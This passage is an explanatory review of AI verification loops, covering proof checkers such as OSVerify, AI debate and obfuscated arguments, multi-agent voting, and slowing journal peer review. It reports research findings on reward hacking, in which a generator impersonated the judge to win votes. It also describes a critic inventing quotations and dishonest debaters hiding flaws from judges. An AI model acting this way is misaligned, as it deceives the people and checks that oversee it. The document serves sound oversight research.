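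Dividing the work makes each mistaken acceptance more damaging. If one accepted fact in 1,000 were wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all 499 facts behind the main theorem were right would be only 61%. Liu, Gao and colleagues report "essentially no false positives" (mistaken acceptances) on the problems they tried, except for proofs that skipped a few steps or relied on an erroneous published result. In later notes, Liu lists occasional mistaken acceptances as a limitation of Danus and warns that false lemmas can accumulate and ruin a run. When someone finds a false fact, the system removes it and everything that depends on it.

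A paper can be faulty even if the verifier accepted every fact in it. Shortening arguments and adding transitions to turn the graph into readable prose can introduce errors, and there may be a gap between two facts that almost fit together. The system therefore runs the verifier again on the finished paper, as a whole if possible and otherwise in self-contained parts.

Danus has no fixed limit on the number of rounds and stops when the verifier accepts either the target theorem or a refutation of it, so it needs another way to deal with stalls. When the main agent reports on a stalled line of work, it must say whether the method has failed or the failures are evidence that the claim is false. If the method has failed, the agents can try another. If the claim seems false, they can look for a counterexample, whereas a generator that can only revise its proof has no good response.

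The best size for a claim depends on the generator. In Danus, agents spent around ten minutes on each fact. Its successor, Pharos, uses stronger models and gives them harder facts that take one to two hours. Liu reports that Danus limits the performance of stronger models.

### Separating the search for faults from the verdict

OSVerify uses different agents to find faults in a proof and to judge those faults. Nie, Ye and colleagues designed it for problems where correct proofs are rare and experts have little time (*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, 2026). It aims to reject as many bad proofs as possible while rejecting no more than a chosen share of good ones, such as 5%.

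OSVerify's first agent, the proposer, examines the whole proof, then each half and then each quarter, always with the full text available. It lists possible errors and explains why each might invalidate the proof. The second agent, the validator, considers one proposed error at a time and labels it "not real", "minor" or "substantial". It judges each error 16 times, and the proof's rejection score is the largest number of "substantial" votes that any one error receives. If three proposed errors receive 2, 15 and 6 such votes, the score is 15, and with a threshold of 14, OSVerify rejects the proof.

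The two agents have opposite instructions, so the proposer can aim for recall and the validator for precision. The proposer should lean toward reporting a missing justification in an essential step, while the validator is told that "False FAIL is worse than missed FAIL", meaning that a wrongful rejection is worse than a missed fault.

Nie and colleagues expected that checking a specific objection would be easier than judging a whole proof. They tested the same model on both tasks, using research-level proofs, and measured how often a randomly chosen bad item received a higher rejection score than a good one, counting ties as half. The result was 68% for whole proofs and 90% for individual objections. The comparison is approximate because people labelled the proofs and another AI model labelled the objections.

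The main experiment used two weak models, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5-mini, to simulate problems beyond a verifier's ability. The table shows the share of bad proofs that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of good ones. Putnam100 and Hard2Verify contain solutions to competition problems, and FirstProof-Eval contains solutions to research problems.

| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
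|---|---|---|---|
| **gpt-oss-120b** | | | |
| Single judge | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Reject if any of 16 judgements rejects | 0% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Vote among 16 judgements, best threshold | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify, trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | | | |
| Single judge | 0% | 66.3% | 0% |
| Reject if any of 16 judgements rejects | 0% | 82.9% | 0% |
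| Vote among 16 judgements, best threshold | 58.1% | 82.9% | 42.6% |
| OSVerify | 82.9% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

A zero means the method couldn't keep wrongful rejections within the limit, so it had to pass everything. Rejecting a proof after any single objection scored zero on two of the three sets with both models. DeepSeekMath-V2's 64 checks use the same kind of rule, but here each proof is judged without a pool of alternatives.

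Taking more votes did not produce the improvement that the second agent did. When Nie and colleagues increased the number of gpt-oss-120b's judgements from 16 to 64, the share of bad Putnam100 proofs rejected fell from 41.4% to 39.7%. On FirstProof-Eval it stayed at 35.6%. When both methods used about 128,000 tokens per Putnam100 proof, voting rejected 41% of bad proofs and OSVerify rejected 86%, so OSVerify's advantage doesn't come simply from using more computation.

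The validator also makes persistent mistakes. When Nie and colleagues required that OSVerify with gpt-oss-120b reject no good proofs, it rejected none of the bad Putnam100 proofs either. Even a threshold of 16 votes out of 16 was too low to meet that requirement, which means the validator confirmed a mistaken objection to at least one good proof all 16 times. A generator-critic loop using this verifier could never accept that proof.

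Nie and colleagues solved this problem on Putnam100 by training the validator on 1,687 proposed errors, rewarding it for telling substantial errors from the rest. It then rejected 85.8% of the bad proofs when no wrongful rejections were allowed. The validator resembles DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier, but OSVerify applies its second check to every proof it reviews, while DeepSeekMath-V2 used meta-verification mainly in training.

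A validator can also improve other critics. Pseudo-formalization checks a proof in self-contained blocks. When its votes had to accept every good proof in Hard2Verify, it rejected none of the bad ones, but with OSVerify's validator it rejected 92.6% of them. Most of this gap comes from one persistent mistake on a good proof. The set has only 37 good proofs, so a 5% limit on wrongful rejections allows just one. Under that limit, pseudo-formalization rejected 89.6% of bad proofs without the validator and 94.4% with it.

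Such small sets also make the 5% limit imprecise in the main table, where it allows two wrongful rejections on Putnam100 and one on each of the other sets. Nie and colleagues also chose each threshold using the same proofs they tested it on, which favors all the methods with adjustable thresholds. In a fairer test on Putnam problems, they set the threshold with 100 other good proofs. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 bad proofs and 2 of 50 good ones, while voting rejected none of either.

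Even the better verifier leaves plenty of work for experts when good proofs are rare. If p is the share of proofs that are right, R the share of bad proofs rejected and w the rate of wrongful rejection, then:

```
proofs to read per right proof = 1 + (1 - p)·(1 - R) / (p·(1 - w))
```

Suppose one proof in 20 is correct and w is 5%. Based on the gpt-oss-120b results for research problems, an expert would read 20 proofs for each correct one without a filter, 13.8 after voting and 9.4 after OSVerify. OSVerify would save the expert a lot of time, but almost nine in ten of the proofs that pass it would still be wrong, so a loop that treated a pass as closure would usually end in false closure.

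### Which faults should block a proof

OSVerify's validator is given a different standard for each problem set. On Hard2Verify, a missing argument is substantial if the result depends on it and it isn't routine. FirstProof-Eval accepts outlines written for experts, so an unproved lemma can be minor if the proof states it and gives a coherent way to prove it. The same omission could therefore block a proof on Hard2Verify but not on FirstProof-Eval. In DeepSeekMath-V2, omitted details lower an otherwise perfect score to 0.5.

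An apparent false alarm may also expose a mistake in the reference labels. Experts had originally marked 42 proofs in Hard2Verify as valid. Nie and colleagues re-examined them and found that five were invalid, and an independent expert agreed. One relied on a theorem that doesn't exist. Under the original labels, a verifier that correctly rejected all five would have had a wrongful-rejection rate of at least 12%.

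The distinction between a real fault and a reason for rejection matters even more for research papers. Using stronger models, OSVerify reviewed 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its field. It found a nontrivial mistake in every one, which OpenAI's own models had missed and human experts confirmed. But the main conclusions still held after revision.

The objections were useful because these mistakes needed correction. But if any confirmed mistake were enough for a final rejection, all 11 papers would have been rejected despite their sound main results. We also can't calculate OSVerify's precision from these findings, because Nie and colleagues count the papers with a confirmed mistake but not the wrong objections.

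In other cases, ordinary AI reviewers nearly accepted a faulty proof. Liu and two collaborators wrote an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem about elliptic curves that had been open for more than 50 years. Twelve rounds of review with Claude models and GPT-6 Astra found no errors in an early draft, so it would have passed under a rule that required 12 clean reviews in a row. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found an error and suggested fixes for the three places it affected.

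Another manuscript concerned a conjecture that the mathematician Joel Kamnitzer had presented in 2022. Liu reports that GPT-6 Pro wrote the first proof and Codex reviewed it, after which OSVerify found a major error that Codex had missed. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found no errors. OSVerify then found a different error that broke the proof. Both objections were serious, though the stricter verifier might have seemed to be stalling the work to someone who counted only the rounds.

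Strict review doesn't always prevent a loop from closing on difficult problems. With OSVerify as its verifier, Rethlas proved three open statements in relative Langlands duality, a research program that connects number theory and geometry, and human experts confirmed the proofs. The same combination later automatically reproduced the Manin constant result, for which GPT-6 Astra alone had needed many rounds of human guidance. Liu, who helped develop OSVerify, presents these as selected results, so they show that such a loop can close on a research problem but not how often it does.

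## How AI debate limits the number of objections

In the loops described so far, the generator has to deal with every objection the critic raises, or at least every serious one. In a debate, the judge reaches a verdict after hearing only a few. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI models on work too difficult for people to judge directly.

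### A single path through the objections

Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge, who may know far less than either model, decides which one said the most true and useful things. That model wins and the other loses.

In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice and Bob debate where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no statement left that could change the judge's mind. Neither debater lists the other points for and against each place. If Alice changes her answer to Hawaii, she loses.

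If every statement allows k replies and the debate lasts n moves, there are k^n possible lines of argument, but a debate follows only one of them:

| Replies to each statement (k) | Moves (n) | Possible lines of argument (k^n) | Statements the judge hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 5 | 6 | 15,625 | 6 |
| 10 | 8 | 100,000,000 | 8 |

One more move in the second row would multiply the lines of argument by five but add only one statement to the debate.

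A single line of debate can stand for the rest only if both debaters choose their strongest moves. If Bob's best objection fails, his weaker ones would have failed too, so the judge doesn't need to hear them. The proposal also depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question.

Counting prime numbers is one example of how debate narrows a disagreement. There are 172 primes below 1,024, but suppose Alice says there are 173. She must also give a count for each half of the range, so she says 97 below 512 and 76 above. The first count is right, so Bob disputes the second. Alice then splits the upper half and Bob picks the part with the wrong count. They repeat this until, after ten halvings in total, they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up and whether that number is prime.

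A debate about code can narrow in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a critic who claims that a function in a large pull request returns the wrong value. The generator traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a step that calls a library. The generator cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the product runs a different version. A person can check which version the product runs without understanding the rest of the pull request.

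In a generator-critic loop, this shortens each check but doesn't necessarily reduce the number of rounds. A debate that exposes one fault is enough to reject a draft, but the draft may have others, which would require more debates after the generator repairs the first.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Bob wins the argument about primes because he knows which half contains the mistake. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that when people debated physics problems in front of human judges, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even when both debaters knew that the conclusion was false. They call this an obfuscated argument.

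Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number. A quick test proves that it has smaller factors, but finding them is extremely hard. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that they exist picks some number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't tell which. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to fool a judge, but they could build less obvious versions for all the physics questions they studied.

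The dishonest debater can split each claim again in the same way. After ten rounds of splitting every claim in two, the argument has 1,024 steps, and perhaps only one is false. A debate that follows a single path, chosen without knowing where the flaw is, has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching it.

The honest critic can then say only that the argument contains a mistake somewhere. If the judge ignores this objection, the false argument passes, which is false closure. But if the judge accepts it, a dishonest critic can use the same objection to block any long, sound argument.

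Checking a few steps of a long argument hardly helps a judge tell whether it is sound or obfuscated. Suppose both kinds are equally common, each argument has 1,024 steps, and an obfuscated one has a single false step. A judge who checks 20 steps at random will find the false step in only 2% of obfuscated arguments. If all 20 steps are correct, the probability that the argument is obfuscated falls only from 50% to 49.5%. A loop that lets objections this hard to check block a draft could therefore stall on any sufficiently long piece of work, however good it is.

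Debaters can't always write out the entire argument for someone to check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version a person can follow may be too long to produce, even when the AI's own computation is short. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can verify only arguments that are small enough to search or that fail only if many steps are wrong. If the 1,024-step argument failed only when a tenth of its steps were false, checking 20 random steps would expose a false one about 88% of the time.

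In Barnes and Christiano's experiments, debates could also stall when the rules picked a debater at random to choose which claim to examine next. A dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question, and the debate might never reach a point the judge could settle. Under their remedy, a debater gives up a little of its score to choose the next claim, and the debate ends when neither side is willing to do so.

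### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the critic express doubt without locating the flaw, but penalize it for unjustified doubt. One model, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then chooses one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. The next round is about that subclaim, and the last round is decided by human judgement.

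In each round, the prover can win points from the estimator in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if it correctly predicts the error's direction. The possible reward grows each round, so an honest prover that catches a false estimate late can make up for earlier losses.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither model knows which. The estimator can reject the original claim while giving each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably choose a true one, for which the estimate is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If the prover splits that subclaim the same way, the estimator gives each of the next ten a 99% chance and the error shrinks to one point, so the estimator loses very little without ever having to find the flaw.

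But a dishonest estimator could also give ten true subclaims a 90% chance each. If the conclusion needs all ten, these small doubts are enough to reject it, and the estimator again loses little. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require arguments to be stable:

```
if each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong,
then P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ·ε
```

The smaller ρ is, the less small doubts can change a conclusion. Suppose we conclude that most studies support a drug because eight of 12 do. If two of the eight are wrong, the majority is gone. If those two are equally likely to be any of the eight, each study has only a 25% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. For a proof that needs all 50 of its lemmas, ρ is 50, because a 2% doubt about each lemma can be enough to reject the whole proof.

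If the prover can give a stable argument made of subclaims it can answer correctly, it can win on average against any estimator. For any dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the prover's gains low without using vastly more computation, even when the argument is unstable. The method therefore errs towards rejecting true claims rather than accepting false ones. If the prover can find only unstable arguments, it loses even when its claim is true. Long proofs are likely to have this problem, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking mathematical subclaims in Lean and using debate for less exact ones.

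The guarantees also have practical limits. The bound on the estimator's computation grows at least eightfold with each extra subclaim in a round, so every claim has to split into only a few subclaims. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. The guarantees describe averages over many questions, so they don't ensure that any particular verdict is right. Three new authors found an error in the main theorem, caused by the definition of stability, and corrected it in a revision dated July 2026.

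The first attempt to train models this way did not work. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) had small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) debate questions about long passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover often produced subclaims that had little to do with the original claim. Guan and Hou argue that the cause is more fundamental than model size, but they had no large model for comparison. They also did not test obfuscated arguments, so it is still unknown whether the method protects against them in practice.

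### Do stronger debaters help the judge?

In Irving and colleagues' original experiment, two agents argued over images of handwritten digits, and the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when it saw six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% when it saw four.

Results for debates in words were less consistent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that earlier one- or two-turn debates between people had not significantly improved judges' accuracy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two influential studies from 2024. Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, and that more persuasive debaters helped further. When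 Kenton and colleagues gave the judge the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat a judge who answered the question without one. Some of the benefit that Khan and colleagues found may therefore have come from debaters quoting a hidden text, which most generator-critic loops don't have.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied a form of debate closer to a generator-critic loop. A strong model wrote an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge that could see everything decided whether the answer was right. The paper compared this with consultancy, in which the strong model defends its answer and there is no critic. The judge's score gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. The last two columns show how often the judge had worked out the matter for itself when its verdict was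 correct.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in judge's score (points) | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

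With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points. In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had almost no advantage, and the judge often summarized its objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to separate the effects of these two conditions, or to rule out that more capable models are better at all of these tasks.

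Where debate helped, it cut the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected about as many right answers as before. Nearly all the benefit came from the first critique. Removing the later speeches left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged, so a judge who can check an objection may need to hear only one.

Training changes the critic's behavior. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Gemini model as both generator and critic on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The generator's reward was the share of the judge's votes for its answer, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. Without a critic, the generator learned to trick the judge. Well over halfway through training, almost all its solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge or the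 other debater.

Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the reward came from the known answers. The gain from the critic is small, but accuracy held up with a critic as training continued and declined without one.

The same reward also trained the critic to keep objecting. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and it often did early in training, but rarely by the end. Some of its objections identified steps that the generator had skipped. Others were trivial, such as complaints that a problem didn't specify whether its numbers were real or complex, and these seldom won a majority of the judge's votes. A loop that required this critic's approval would almost never end, but in a debate the judge can accept an answer while the critic is still objecting.

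Debate limits objections only if the judge can resist the critic. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues capped critiques at 150 words. The cap also leaves less room to explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the generator reply restored accuracy to nearly the level reached with the normal judge. Rebuttals may therefore matter more with a dishonest critic or a weak judge than they did in Elasky and colleagues' tests.

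Making a critic more persuasive may not make it more useful. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by sampling 50 answers to each question and 50 critiques of each answer, then favouring those that did best with the judge. On programming, logic and Lean problems, adding a critic generally led to better answers than optimizing the answers against the judge alone. Choosing the most effective critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no further difference, but the experiment used only 28 questions and could have missed a small benefit.

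The critics could not reason privately, so they sometimes announced and withdrew several supposed flaws before finding a real one. By then, the judge was suspicious of the real one too, so false alarms in a debate can cause a judge to dismiss a correct objection.

Human judges have a similar problem because, as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out, exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognizes it. Carro and colleagues tested people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft policy. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy produced no improvement. Debate substantially corrected mistaken beliefs, but guessing would have scored 50%, so these judges would still have made many wrong decisions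 in a review.

AI judges started out much more accurate and gained less. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. The debaters outperformed the judges on standard benchmarks, but that alone did not make the debates helpful.

### Multi-agent debate and voting

Researchers also use "debate" for a method with no judge or assigned sides. In multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually for a few rounds. The final answer is the one that most of them give. The exchange does not narrow to one disputed claim, and it uses much more computation than a vote on the models' first answers. Five models that revise their answers three times produce 20 answers instead of five.

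*Debate or Vote* (2025) found that simple voting accounted for most of the gains that others had credited to debate. It tested voting alone by letting models vote without reading one another's answers. Average accuracy on seven tests rose from 72.1% for a single answer to 76.9% with a vote for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 62.0% to 72.4% for a second model. These are small, older models, and stronger ones might learn more from each other's arguments.

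Discussion can improve on a vote only by changing the majority's answer from wrong to right. Suppose two of five models have the right answer and the other three share a wrong one. The two must persuade at least one of the three. But if three models start with the right answer and the other two share a wrong one, the majority becomes wrong if just one of the three switches to the wrong answer. As in single-model self-correction, the result depends on how often wrong answers turn right and right answers turn wrong. In a discussion, however, each model also sees how many others disagree with it.

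Carro and colleagues observed this pressure in panels of judges who discussed a debate before deciding. When the judges were similar, those in a correct minority abandoned their answer more often than those in an incorrect minority corrected theirs, even though the judges with the right answer had reported more confidence beforehand. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) likewise warns that agents in a multi-agent debate can converge on a wrong answer under social pressure. A loop that treats agreement as settling the question will accept that answer, and further rounds are unlikely to help once no agent objects.

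Some newer methods give the majority more influence, and others give it less. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) shows every model the most common answer from the previous round to encourage them to check the consensus or focus on their disagreements. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) instead tries to identify when the minority is right and the vote should be overturned.

In Carro and colleagues' experiments, a weighted vote among several human judges, taken without discussion, raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result of any method tried with people. None of the group methods significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges, even with larger panels. The makeup of the panel did affect how minorities behaved. In panels of diverse judges, wrong minorities corrected themselves more often than right ones gave way, the reverse of the pattern in other panels.

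## How journal review came to demand more revision

Academic journals ran a similar loop long before AI developers did. An author submits a paper, and an editor sends it to referees, experts in the subject who write down their objections. The editor then accepts the paper, rejects it, or invites the author to revise and resubmit. Because journals keep dated records, researchers can check whether referees came to demand more over the decades.

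### Slower acceptance at economics journals

The most detailed records come from economics. In *The Slowdown of the Economics Publishing Process*, Ellison (2002) assembled data on more than 5,000 papers. The table shows the average number of months from submission to acceptance at the five most prestigious journals, including the time authors spent on revisions.

| Journal | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 1999 |
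|---|---|---|---|---|
| Econometrica | 8.8 | 14.0 | 22.9 | 26.3 |
| Review of Economic Studies | 10.9 | 21.5 | 21.2 | 28.8 |
| Quarterly Journal of Economics | 8.1 | 12.7 | 22.0 | 13.0 |
| American Economic Review | – | 13.5 | 12.7 | 21.1 |
| Journal of Political Economy | – | 9.5 | 13.3 | 20.3 |

A few figures are from a neighbouring year, and some leave out the editor's check of the final revision. The slowdown affected nearly every paper. Of the papers the Review of Economic Studies published in 1975, 70% were accepted within a year. Of 28 published in 1995, only three were accepted in less than 16 months.

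Slow referees explain only a small part of the slowdown. At Econometrica, authors waited about as long for a first decision in the late 1990s as in the late 1970s. At the American Economic Review, the first decision took about a month and a half longer, roughly 15% of the total increase since 1986. Ellison attributes most of the slowdown to more and larger revisions.

Old index cards at the Quarterly Journal of Economics show how the practice changed:

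| Year of publication | Months to acceptance | Revisions per paper | Revisions before acceptance | Months authors took over a first revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 1960 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 1970 | 8.1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 1980 | 12.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 22.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| 1997 | 11.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.7 |

In 1960, the editors usually accepted a paper first and asked for changes afterwards. Only five of that year's papers received a request to revise and resubmit. By 1990, every revision came before the decision. Referees were raising more objections, but the acceptance rule had also changed, and editors now withheld acceptance over objections that would not have prevented it before.

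The revisions probably grew too. Ellison found that the editors' and referees' comments on a 1960 paper ran to 351 words, and those on a 1972 paper to 755. The comments on his own paper ran to more than 3,800 words, although he thought the journal had asked for a fairly small revision. Three papers prove little, but authors also took more than twice as long over a first revision in 1997 as in 1970, even though they had word processors by then.

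The last row of the table shows that a journal can ask for more revisions and still finish reviews sooner. After its editors changed in 1991, the Quarterly Journal of Economics cut its total review time almost in half while asking for slightly more revisions. The new editors made first decisions faster and judged many revisions quickly without going back to the referees.

### Explanations that fall short

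Time to acceptance at the top journals rose by 12 to 18 months over 30 years. Ellison tested the explanations that editors and other economists suggested to him. For each one, he checked whether the supposed change had happened and whether papers or journals more affected by it had longer reviews.

| Possible cause | What the data show | Slowdown explained |
|---|---|---|
| Longer papers | Each extra page goes with about five more days of review | About two months |
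| More coauthors | In the 1990s, each extra author went with about one more month | A week or two |
| More competition for space | Review tends to lengthen at journals that rise in standing | Three or four months |
| Fairer treatment of outsiders | Publication was no less concentrated among top universities | None found |
| More specialized research | Economists had not clearly become more specialized | None found |
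| Busier editors | Submissions had grown little, and journals had more editors | None found |
| Cheaper revision with computers | Empirical papers, which gained most from computers, slowed down no more than theoretical ones | None found, though hard to measure |

Even the successful explanations are uncertain. Longer papers may take longer to review, but a paper may also grow because referees keep asking for additions. The estimate for competition depends on leaving out one observation, the Quarterly Journal of Economics in the 1990s, when the journal became both faster and more prestigious. With that observation included, there is no clear relationship between a journal's standing and its review times.

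If we accept all three estimates, they add up to about six months at most. Ellison concludes that well over half of the slowdown remains unexplained.

One of Ellison's tests bears on whether a stronger critic prolongs review. He expected papers to move faster when the editor knew their subject well, because such an editor could see at once which changes would be enough. He measured how far each paper lay from its editor's own field, on a scale from 0 (the same field) to 1 (an unrelated field). Papers in unrelated fields took about 144 fewer days than papers in the editor's own field.

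One editor gave a plausible reason why journals came to demand more revision. He could always think of several ways to improve a paper in his own specialty. When he handled a paper outside it, on international trade, and the referees had few comments, he only had to decide yes or no. An expert critic who can always suggest an improvement may therefore keep a review open longer than a less expert one.

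The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Fields with many editors may have slow reviews for other reasons, and once Ellison allowed for differences between fields, the gap shrank to 68 days and could have been due to chance. For many of the papers, he also had to guess which editor had handled them. Still, he found no sign that expertise shortened reviews.

### A theory of drifting standards

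The economics profession had not changed enough to explain the slowdown, so Ellison considered whether standards could drift without any outside cause. *Evolving Standards for Academic Publishing* (Ellison, 2002) models every paper as having two kinds of quality. The first, q, is the importance of its main idea. The second, r, or polish, covers what authors usually improve in revision, such as robustness checks, extensions, exposition and discussion of earlier work.

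The model has many authors and one journal, which has room for a fixed share of their papers. Each author has one unit of time to divide between developing an idea and revising the paper. The standard consists of a weight on ideas, α, and a threshold, z:

```
a paper meets the standard if   α·q + (1 - α)·r ≥ z
polish the referee demands:     r(q) = (z - α·q) / (1 - α)
```

Review then proceeds in four steps:

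1. The author spends some time on the idea. More time tends to produce a better idea, but luck also matters.
2. The referee sees q and tells the author how much polish the paper needs.
3. The author spends some or all of the remaining time on revision. The result again depends partly on luck, and revision can't change q.
4. The editor accepts the papers with the highest totals until the journal is full.

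In Ellison's main example, the journal has room for 30% of papers, ideas and polish have equal weight (α = 0.5), and the threshold is about 0.504. Authors spend 83% of their time on the idea, which gives them a q between 0 and 0.83. If q is 0.8, the referee asks for polish of 0.21, which the author can certainly achieve. If q is 0.6, the referee asks for 0.41, and the author spends all the remaining time on revision, with about a 61% chance of success. If q is below 0.48, no revision could be enough, so the author doesn't try.

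The papers that only just miss acceptance are therefore more polished, on average, than those the journal accepts, because their authors have revised them as much as possible to make up for weaker ideas.

The model does not determine α, the weight on ideas. For any α, some threshold fills the journal exactly, so a profession could agree to care mostly about ideas or mostly about polish, and either convention would sustain itself. Ellison compares these conventions to other social norms, such as standards of politeness.

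#### How referees learn the standard

Nobody publishes α and z, so referees have to infer them. They have two sources of evidence, which are the demands they and their colleagues receive as authors, and the editor's decisions on papers they have refereed. In each period, they find the standard that best fits this evidence and move their beliefs part of the way towards it:

```
new belief = old belief + k × (best fit - old belief),   0 < k < 1
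```

If referees ask for slightly too much, too few papers meet their standard, and the editor has to fill the journal with some that fall just short. Most of these have weaker ideas and a lot of polish, because their authors revised as hard as they could. The referees correctly conclude that the overall standard is lower than they thought, but they also wrongly conclude that polish counts for more than they thought.

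A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this happens. A referee believes that α is 0.5 and z is 0.53. Her own paper had a q of 0.8, and she was told to reach an r of 0.26, which fits her belief exactly. She then sees the editor accept a paper with a q of 0.5 and an r of 0.52, which totals 0.51 by her standard and should have been rejected. To make sense of both decisions, she adopts the only standard that puts both papers exactly on the threshold, α = 0.46 and z = 0.51, and so gives less weight to ideas than before.

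Ellison also assumes that authors are slightly overconfident. They think their first drafts are a little more polished than they are, so they believe that referees have held them to a higher standard than the real one. When they referee other people's papers, they apply this imagined standard. The editor again accepts papers that the referees expected to fail, and the referees again conclude that polish matters more than they thought. If referees judged their own work accurately, they would soon stop asking for too much and the drift would end.

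The bias can be very small. In Ellison's simulation, authors overestimate their polish by 0.01, and the weight on ideas falls from 0.8 to 0.4 over about 200 periods. Nobody decides to change the standard, and the change in any one period is barely noticeable.

The drift stops when no idea is good enough to guarantee that its author can get the paper accepted. With the example's values, this happens when α is about 0.34. At that point, ignoring the small bias, authors keep 34% of their time for revision, up from 17% when α was 0.5. The average polish of published papers rises from 0.40 to 0.55, but the average quality of their ideas falls from 0.70 to 0.53.

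Ellison notes that, besides being overconfident, referees might lengthen their lists of demands to impress editors with their thoroughness or to hold back their rivals. Anything that keeps referees asking for slightly more than authors can deliver has the same effect. A temporary disturbance could also have a lasting effect. If an editor who favors revision serves for a few years, referees may learn a new standard and keep it after the editor leaves.

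### How well the theory fits

The theory fits a slowdown that was gradual, widespread and unplanned. Few of the editors Ellison consulted knew how much review times had grown, and none described the longer process as a deliberate choice. In 1981, the editors of the Journal of Political Economy called the delays "a most unsatisfactory trend" and made reversing it their major goal. Average review times at the journal still more than doubled by 1999.

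Other disciplines changed in the same direction. Ellison reports that the average time from submission to final resubmission roughly doubled between 1975 and 1999 at both the Journal of the ACM, in computer science, and Cell, in biology. It rose from 10.4 to 21.0 months at the Journal of the ACM, but only from 1.2 to 2.2 months at Cell. Papers in most fields also grew longer and included more references. Drifting norms could explain a trend shared across fields, but so could a shared outside cause, such as cheaper computing.

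Differences between fields within economics are better evidence. If standards are conventions, groups of researchers who mostly review one another should develop different ones. In the 1990s, econometrics papers took an average of 25.7 months at the top five journals, while urban economics papers took 14.4. Fields with slow reviews at these journals also tended to have them at their own specialist journals, with a correlation of 0.81 across 11 fields.

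Some subjects may be harder to review, so Ellison also compared branches of economic theory, which should differ less in difficulty. Papers on general equilibrium took 27.9 months and papers on welfare economics took 16.9. The differences between branches remained significant after he controlled for the journal and each paper's characteristics.

The data also support the idea that referees ask for less polish when the main idea is better. Papers that later attracted more citations, and papers that editors placed near the front of an issue, had spent less time in review. But this advantage grew between the 1970s and the 1990s, when it should have shrunk if the weight on ideas had been falling.

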